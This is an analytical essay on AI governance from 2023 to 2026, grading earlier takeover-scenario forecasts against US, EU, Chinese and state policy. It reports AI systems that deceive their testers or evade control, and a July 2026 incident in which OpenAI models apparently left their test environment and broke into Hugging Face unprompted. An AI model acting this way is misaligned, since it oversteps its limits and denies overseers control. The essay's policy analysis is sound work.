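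Hobbhahn could still reply that his incidents take place in the 2030s, after people have had years to get used to AI, while the public in 2023 was reacting to something new. That reaction also depended on a public release. If a company kept its strongest model for its own use, no one would have anything to react to, and the basement story would become somewhat more plausible again, with a large company in place of the basement.

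### Was there a fire alarm after all?

Barnett treated the mobilisation as evidence against Yudkowsky's essay. The best defence of the essay is that Yudkowsky made a narrower claim, that no unmistakable sign short of AGI itself would make it common knowledge that action was due. That held in 2023, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the talk of extinction while Hinton and Bengio were warning about it. The three had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

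Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* listed the signs that sceptical scientists said would convince them, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation. ChatGPT came close enough that a reader of the essay asked in a comment whether it now counted as AGI, but there was no agreed threshold to settle the question. Experts also continued to disagree about how close AGI was after OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025.

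He was less accurate on the details. In 2017 he expected prestigious lab heads to mock fears of extinction until the end, but in 2023 three of the most prominent signed a statement that extinction was a real risk. His joke about Hollywood was closer to what happened. The Associated Press reported that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David, and an aide said it had given him more to worry about. But the film came out in July, and the White House had been meeting AI companies since May, so the film can't have started the process.

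The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement was close to a deliberate fire alarm. In a short introduction, the Center wrote that the statement was partly meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The situation fits Latané and Darley's smoky-room experiment well. According to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Many researchers saw a danger, and the statement let them see that others did too.

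It became common knowledge that a respectable scientist could worry about extinction. The signatories did not agree on when AGI would arrive or what to do about it, and so many of them could sign the statement because it was a single sentence that proposed no policy.

The claim that there would be no fire alarm for AI held, but governments acted anyway. Many readers had concluded from the claim that governments would do nothing, which did not follow and turned out to be wrong. Unlike students in a waiting room, who fear looking foolish, a prime minister can gain from acting first, and states often legislate while experts are still arguing.

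### What the attention produced

Executive Order 14110 is the best document for judging whether governments took serious action. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

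Biden's executive order on AI, issued eleven months after ChatGPT's release, addressed the central fear of the takeover scenarios. Its definition of the models that worried officials covers systems that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, as well as systems that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The reporting threshold in Gwern's fictional accord works out at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold in Biden's order was more than twenty times higher, and by outside estimates GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it. Gwern's accord also required approval in advance, whereas Biden's order required companies only to inform the government and gave officials no new power to stop a training run.

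Hobbhahn's forecast about overloaded laws looks accurate here. Most of the order covered other subjects, including civil rights, workers, privacy, and visas for foreign researchers. The safety provisions were kept intact, probably because a president can sign an order without bargaining over it in Congress. The next president could cancel it the same way, as Trump did in January 2025.

The two safety institutes were a new kind of public body, with staff who could examine the most capable models. But neither had a legal right to demand access to a model, and the American institute received only about $10 million in its first budget.

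| Claim within the assumption | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments won't notice the risk before a disaster | Failed | The leaders of two governments discussed loss of control within a year of ChatGPT, with no disaster |
| No event short of AGI will make it common knowledge that action is due | Held | Experts disagreed about ChatGPT and about later milestones |
| The public forgets each serious AI incident within days | Untested | Nothing like Hobbhahn's engineered virus or escaped medical AI has happened |
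| Governments do too little to prevent a takeover | Untested | No AI system has attempted one, and experts disagree about how much would be enough |

The last grade depends on how hard the technical problem is. Barnett asked Habryka which policies he still expected governments not to adopt, and Habryka named any testing regime that would work even if a model deliberately deceived its testers. Barnett was sceptical. He thought AI would improve gradually enough for researchers to demonstrate deception in weaker models, and that regulators would respond to the evidence. He accepted that the problem might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, but saw no strong evidence that it was. He worried more about clumsy rules like the 1998 US copyright law that banned bypassing digital locks even for harmless purposes.

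MIRI and Barnett drew almost opposite lessons from the same year's events. Barnett thought substantial regulation would come anyway, so he wanted people worried about AI to focus on improving that regulation and to be wary of broad public campaigns. MIRI still thought current trends would probably lead to human extinction, and had lost confidence that technical research would succeed in time. Because the public had listened, it began to prioritize policy and communications over research. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided they had to.

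Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She expected more from persuading decision-makers inside the AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

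## Did political attention keep growing after 2023?

In November 2023, Barnett answered the old scenarios with a forecast that can now be checked against three years of events. He wrote that by far the most likely outcome was that society would adopt broad safety rules as stronger AI systems came into wide use, as it had with many earlier technologies. He expected the rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved, and popular fear of losing control to grow alongside them.

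He gave a 60–90% probability that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. His examples included running a model through a rigorous simulation, questioning it after tampering with its internal parameters (he compared this to getting it drunk), and having a separate "lie detector" model check its answers. Testers might also search a model's internal workings for hidden motives, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that one would be honest. He didn't claim that any of these methods was foolproof.

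The United States has no such rule in December 2026, but this is weak evidence against his forecast of 60–90% over eleven years. If the chance is the same every year, his forecast implies about 8–19% a year. The chance of no rule in the first three years would then be 53–78%, so this outcome was likely even if he was right. It lowers his range only to about 49–81%. His claim about the general direction of rules is easier to check, because it should show up in every period.

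### Two fears about too much success

Earlier in 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that campaigners might have won attention too soon. Its author thought AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away. The author expected that by 2028 people would have had several years of useful AI and some ordinary harms, so the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger approached. The author advised campaigners not to gloat, because they might lose the public debate again within five years.

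Some commenters doubted that many people would accuse the 2023 campaigners of crying wolf, because they thought AI would keep doing impressive things. Another commenter replied that if impressive products seemed harmless, people would be less willing to believe in the danger.

Bostrom, by contrast, told the online magazine UnHerd that he had begun to worry that concern about AI would overshoot and lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. He still wanted somewhat more concern than there was. But if public and official attitudes kept changing for a few more years as fast as they had in the past one, he reasoned, the result would be something like a permanent ban. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. The LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reprints the passage.

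Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that underreaction was still much more likely than overreaction and would do much more harm. Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, expected society to do both, taking dramatic actions that didn't help much and failing to take fairly simple ones that would help a lot more.

Official concern about the danger did fall, and long before 2028. The commenters on the forum were right that AI would keep improving, but wrong about how this would affect politics. The main cause of the fall was a change of president, which was not part of any of these arguments.

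### Washington changes direction

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI along with a long list of others. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists it as item (ggg) in section 2 of Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended AI companies' duty to report their largest training runs.

Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set the goal of policy as "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three of his advisers to look for actions agencies had taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of this goal, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. He also ordered an action plan within 180 days. The word "safe" appears once in the new order, in the title of Biden's.

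The White House published the plan in July 2025 as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". It still gave safety some attention, recommending research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a January 2026 hearing, presents the plan as a starting point for laws to promote American innovation. When Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, he described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

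The turn had started before the election, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In October 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that presented the government as a supporter of frontier AI companies in a contest with China. Biden's officials had also started to describe a public research computing programme, first meant as a counterweight to industry, as a competitiveness project. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Biden's order would probably have survived a different election result, but the political mood of 2023 might have faded anyway.

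U.S. officials wrote more about AI in 2025 than before, but mostly about who would lead in it. The question of whether anyone would stay in control of AI nearly disappeared from federal policy.

### New names for the safety institutes

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of a press release that gave the renamed American institute largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without "safety" in the name.

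In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He made CAISI, which tests AI models, the industry's main point of contact in the government. He also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

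CAISI kept much of the old institute's role. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and could still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and test models for national security risks. By 2026 it had such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Realistic AI Futures 2025–2040* (2026), an overview on a personal website.

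Biden's order had named models that might evade human control through deception, the risk closest to the takeover scenarios. Lutnick left this out of his written instructions to CAISI, which he told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with AI from adversary countries. This omission matters more for Barnett's forecast than the office's new name, because any American test for deception would probably start there.

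Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change of emphasis looks like part of the same shift, and it came days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. But the shift in Britain was mostly one of presentation, since the institute went on studying loss of control and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025.

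The American body has since changed its name again, to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. It keeps much of its 2025 mission, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name uses the word that Bostrom chose as the title of his warning, although the office's main job is to work with industry.

### "Our AGI first"

One earlier text, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), came close to the language of 2025. It is a September 2021 chat, which MIRI later published, in which Yudkowsky answered questions from invited, mostly anonymous participants. One participant asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid of AI research that every project became harder.

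Yudkowsky doubted that it would gain more than three months or two years. He said it would use up a great deal of goodwill, and people might conclude that AI had to be a government project. The participant pointed out that public hostility had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that it had also blocked any good uses and pushed the science into other countries. He thought public fear was powerful but didn't move in a smart direction. He suggested that "opportunistic government officials" might turn fear of AI into "We must have Our AGI first", so that it would be good and the country could win. He thought this much more realistic than a public panic that campaigners could steer.

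| Part of the prediction | What happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Officials demand to be first | Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy, and his staff called their plan "Winning the Race" |
| They say that "our" AI will be good | Trump's January order linked dominance to "human flourishing" and to systems free from "ideological bias" |
| They draw on public fear of AI | Mostly no. They treated safety rules as an obstacle |
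| The government builds the AI itself | No. Private companies build it |

Yudkowsky predicted the slogan correctly but was mostly wrong about how it would come about. According to the AI Now Institute, Trump's allies spread fear of Chinese control over the world's AI infrastructure, and Trump described regulation as a way for America to lose. His officials didn't redirect people's fear of runaway machines. There is also little sign that the 2023 campaigns caused the talk of a race. In March 2021, six months before the chat, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had already urged the United States to win a technology contest with China. Still, Yudkowsky had said only "maybe", and his prediction is a better guide to 2025 than anything Barnett wrote two years later.

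### Mythos and the June order

Concern about hacking brought the White House's attention back to dangerous AI. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Within weeks, Trump's staff had drafted an executive order on access to such models before release and invited AI executives to the White House to watch him sign it, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

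Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May but called it off hours before. He reportedly backed out after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The revision cut the maximum time for government access from 90 days to 30.

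*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is called, works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, helps to build secret benchmarks of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Its director then decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
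3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together.

The second and third steps are voluntary. Trump specified in the same section that the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. This was a change from January 2025, when Trump ordered advisers to look for obstacles to AI dominance. The new order also uses a model's capabilities as its measure, whereas Biden's used the amount of computation that went into training. But it covers only hacking, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework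 in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not judge it.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department took much harsher action. It sent Anthropic a letter barring the company from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

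According to Anthropic, officials acted because they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept Fable's users from its hacking abilities (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The company called the method narrow and said it would draw similar abilities out of other companies' models, which the government had not acted against. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government had not published its letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so outsiders could not check its legal reasoning.

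The letter may not have been mainly about safety. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to agree that the Pentagon could use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security.

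Officials first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the ban on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that a licence "is no longer required". The government had required a licence for the two models for eighteen days, starting just after the president said he had no plans for licensing. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

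Miles's 2023 guess fits this month well. Officials took a dramatic step against one company's products and then withdrew it, and they still did not require tests of any company's products.

### The autumn calls to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace of development. Two days later, Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Trump responded to public warnings from the people who build AI by stressing the need to win. This is closer to the mechanism Yudkowsky described in his chat five years earlier than anything that happened in 2025.

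On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch for executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg. He and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn some of the steps into law "over time". Asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Biden had also collected voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023.

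Congress was busier than it had been in 2025 but passed nothing that month. In June, members of both parties had circulated a draft federal framework that would also temporarily suspend some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). On the day of the lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which one objection can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he was writing his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In a newspaper article the same day, the Republican Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing.

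Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) covers the lunch and the Senate exchange. The table lists Warner's bill with the earlier federal measures.

| Measure | Models covered | What companies had to do | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Report the training, security measures and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
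| Trump's order, June 2026 | Models the NSA director judges advanced at hacking | Nothing; they may offer access | In force |
| Commerce letter, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Get a licence before giving foreigners access | Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days |
| Warner's bill, September 2026 | New frontier models | Give 45 days' access, keep a safety plan, report incidents | Cruz blocked the request to pass it |

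Warner's bill went further than Biden's order. It would have created a safety board with enforceable technical standards and required companies to report any incident that posed an imminent threat to national security within 72 hours. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, supported it as part of an approach that would "help us maintain control". So the fear of losing control had returned to the Senate, but it was still missing from Trump's order.

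Real incidents were part of the reason. Roll Call reported that by late September, news of AI models hacking into government databases was increasingly common and companies had disclosed safety incidents of their own. Senator Brian Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic event happened before the November election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Gwern's story also puts a major incident before the government response, a sequence that Biden's 2023 order had seemed to disprove.

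The testing office also came under closer political control. In November, the Associated Press reported (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026) that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the testing office's independence. More attention from the president's staff could make the testing office more important, less candid, or both.

### Rise, reversal and partial return

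Federal attention to the dangers of AI rose in 2023, fell sharply in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026. The recovery was narrower than the 2023 rise. It centred on hacking and relied on voluntary access, and its only binding measure lasted less than three weeks.

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021: officials may turn public fear into a race | Partly held | The race became policy, mostly without using public fear of AI |
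| Forum post, 2023: campaigners may lose the debate again within five years | Partly held | Washington turned away in under two, after an election and not because AI had disappointed |
| Barnett, 2023: rules grow stricter and wider as AI improves | Failed for federal rules | Trump cancelled the main one as models improved |
| Barnett, 2023: American rules with tests for deception before 2035 | Untested | Eight years remain |

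The grade for Barnett's general forecast covers only the federal government. States and the European Union passed their own laws in the same years.

In the invented example, after one busy year and one quiet one, the probabilities of the three views about governments were 0.49 for "cycles", 0.31 for "ignore" and 0.20 for "respond". If 2025 was the quiet year and 2026 was another like 2023, with 2024 left out as mixed, the same made-up likelihoods raise "cycles" to 0.66 and "respond" to 0.27, and lower "ignore" to 0.07. If the sceptic's 0.3 replaces 0.1 as the chance of a year like 2026 under "ignore", "cycles" still leads, at 0.58. "Cycles" is the best of the three views, but it was meant to describe attention that fades on its own, and in 2025 a new president ended that attention on purpose.

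None of the eleven works from before 2023 predicted that a newly elected leader would cancel the rules, or that anyone would then start to rebuild them under another name. In their plots, rules never come, miss the dangerous system, or break down under pressure. Hobbhahn came closest on the politics by forecasting a culture war over AI safety. Trump's complaint about "engineered social agendas" and Lutnick's about censorship fit that forecast well. But Hobbhahn expected the culture war to muddle the laws that governments passed, while in Washington it helped justify removing the rules.

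## How quickly did binding rules arrive?

The US federal government cancelled its main AI rule and then looked for a replacement, while other governments wrote their own rules. By December 2026, China, the European Union and California had binding rules (rules with penalties) in force for companies that build general-purpose AI models. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in January 2027.

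In most of the older scenarios, governments pass no binding rules, pass them too late, or pass ones that change little. Only Kokotajlo described the rules in place in a particular year that readers can now check.

### Kokotajlo's patchwork

He predicted that in 2026 countries would have a patchwork of rules against AI-powered propaganda, full of odd gaps and often badly enforced. He also expected Western governments to be "gears-locked", or jammed.

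He was right about the patchwork. When Illinois passed its law on frontier AI in July 2026, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) described it as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. But most of these laws deal with subjects other than frontier AI. ZwillGen (2025) listed state bills on frontier models, companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also describes New York's rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

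The EU has the closest match to Kokotajlo's propaganda rules. Since August 2026, organisations there have had to label deepfakes and disclose when AI wrote a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. A political campaign can still use AI to persuade people as long as it discloses this. American states have less room for rules of this kind. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's laws on deceptive election deepfakes, one of them for violating free speech.

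The part about poor enforcement also fits Europe. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI. Kokotajlo's forecast of patchwork regulation therefore partly held, but the regulation addressed a different problem from the one he predicted.

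The claim about gridlocked governments was also partly right. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, though in 2025 it almost unanimously passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The claim was wrong about the European Union, which passed one of the longest technology laws in its history, and about the three state legislatures.

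### Counting from ChatGPT

The table shows the number of months from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the day each duty starts to apply, because a signature alone doesn't bind anyone.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Months after ChatGPT | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Use lawful training data, keep out banned content, and pass a security assessment if a public service can sway opinion | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
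| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model and its training data; for the riskiest models, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 32 and 44 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | 37 | $1 million per violation |
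| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and model reports, report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | 49 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | File a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers; a year later, publish a framework and pay for yearly outside audits | 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 | 49 and 61 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
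| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks and keep humans in oversight where AI affects areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | 60 and 68 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

China was fastest partly because its regulators can issue measures without a vote in parliament, and partly because they had already started. They wrote their rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar technology, before ChatGPT's release, and the rules took effect six weeks after it, on 10 January 2023.

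The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments and members of the European Parliament added those during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, 51 months after the proposal, and its first duties for high-risk systems will start 79 months after the proposal. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took 76 months from proposal to application, so the EU has regulated AI at about its usual speed.

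President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs but lasted less than fifteen months. The first American statute on frontier AI, California's, took effect more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

### What held the rules up

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely, including any training still under way. The bill would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

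Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report stressed transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put its findings into a new bill, SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Lawmakers then weakened the new bill further. *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a committee analysis, reports that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made companies' assessments of models in internal use confidential, and stopped requiring companies to report some kinds of incident unless actual harm resulted. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

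New York went through much the same process with a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required yearly audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations with a text copied almost word for word from California's law, and legislators won back some of their provisions. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also mentions pressure from the technology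 industry.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amendments removed the ban on deployment, the audits and a section protecting whistleblowers, but made a few provisions tougher. The law now counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the first version required at least 100. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also add reporting requirements without new legislation.

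Illinois brought back audits with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial stake in the company and must see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

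In Washington, D.C., opponents of state AI laws tried to block them altogether through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that even in a race, giving up safety rules would gain a lead of only months, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules can help innovation, but most of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

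On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike out the moratorium on state AI laws. In December, after another attempt in Congress had failed, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. The order couldn't cancel the laws itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law seven months after the order. The 2025 State of AI Report had predicted that Trump would issue such an order and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional, but the 2026 edition recorded no such ruling. By March the White House was instead urging Congress to override the states, which Congress had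 already failed to do twice in 2025. The kind of government deadlock Kokotajlo imagined therefore prevented a federal safety law but also protected the state ones, an effect his story doesn't suggest.

In November 2025, the European Commission itself proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have started. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

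This is a mild case of the scenario Critch described in 2021, in which strict countries loosen their rules to keep up with lax ones. But the Commission kept the original schedule for the duties on the most capable models, which matter most for a takeover.

### Could officials stop a dangerous training run?

In most takeover scenarios, the danger begins before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally. China's measures don't cover that stage. They let officials suspend services offered to the public in China, such as chatbots, but exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public.

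The EU's powers are the strongest in the table. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the Commission's AI Office can escalate:

1. It can demand documents, such as technical reports and summaries of training data.
2. If the documents don't settle the matter, it can examine the model itself, bring in independent experts and ask for the source code.
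3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Each step is backed by fines. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the last step the European Commission can take under Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, and the article doesn't mention training. The Commission can request "mitigation measures" after an evaluation, and a bold official might argue that these include a pause in further training. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

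Binding rules had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without anyone telling them to. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers days later. Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

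Even so, the AI Office moved quickly by the standards of European regulators. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

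California's law probably didn't require OpenAI to report a break-in of this kind. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require a death or injury, or huge damage from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that hacks another company and hurts nobody would usually fall outside all four.

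SB 53 also gives no official the power to halt anything. The attorney general can only sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. The law mainly targets companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

A company that fails to follow its published framework violates the law, so breaking a promise in the framework to stop training at some level of danger could lead to a penalty. But the company writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

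Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois has the same rule. The rule covers training, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people and contains nothing about the model's safety. The penalty in both states is $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid fees (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) has the New York text), so ignoring the rule for a year would cost a company $365,000 and those fees.

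None of these laws gives officials an explicit power to stop a training run because it is dangerous. SB 1047 came closest, but it would have given the company control of the shutdown switch.

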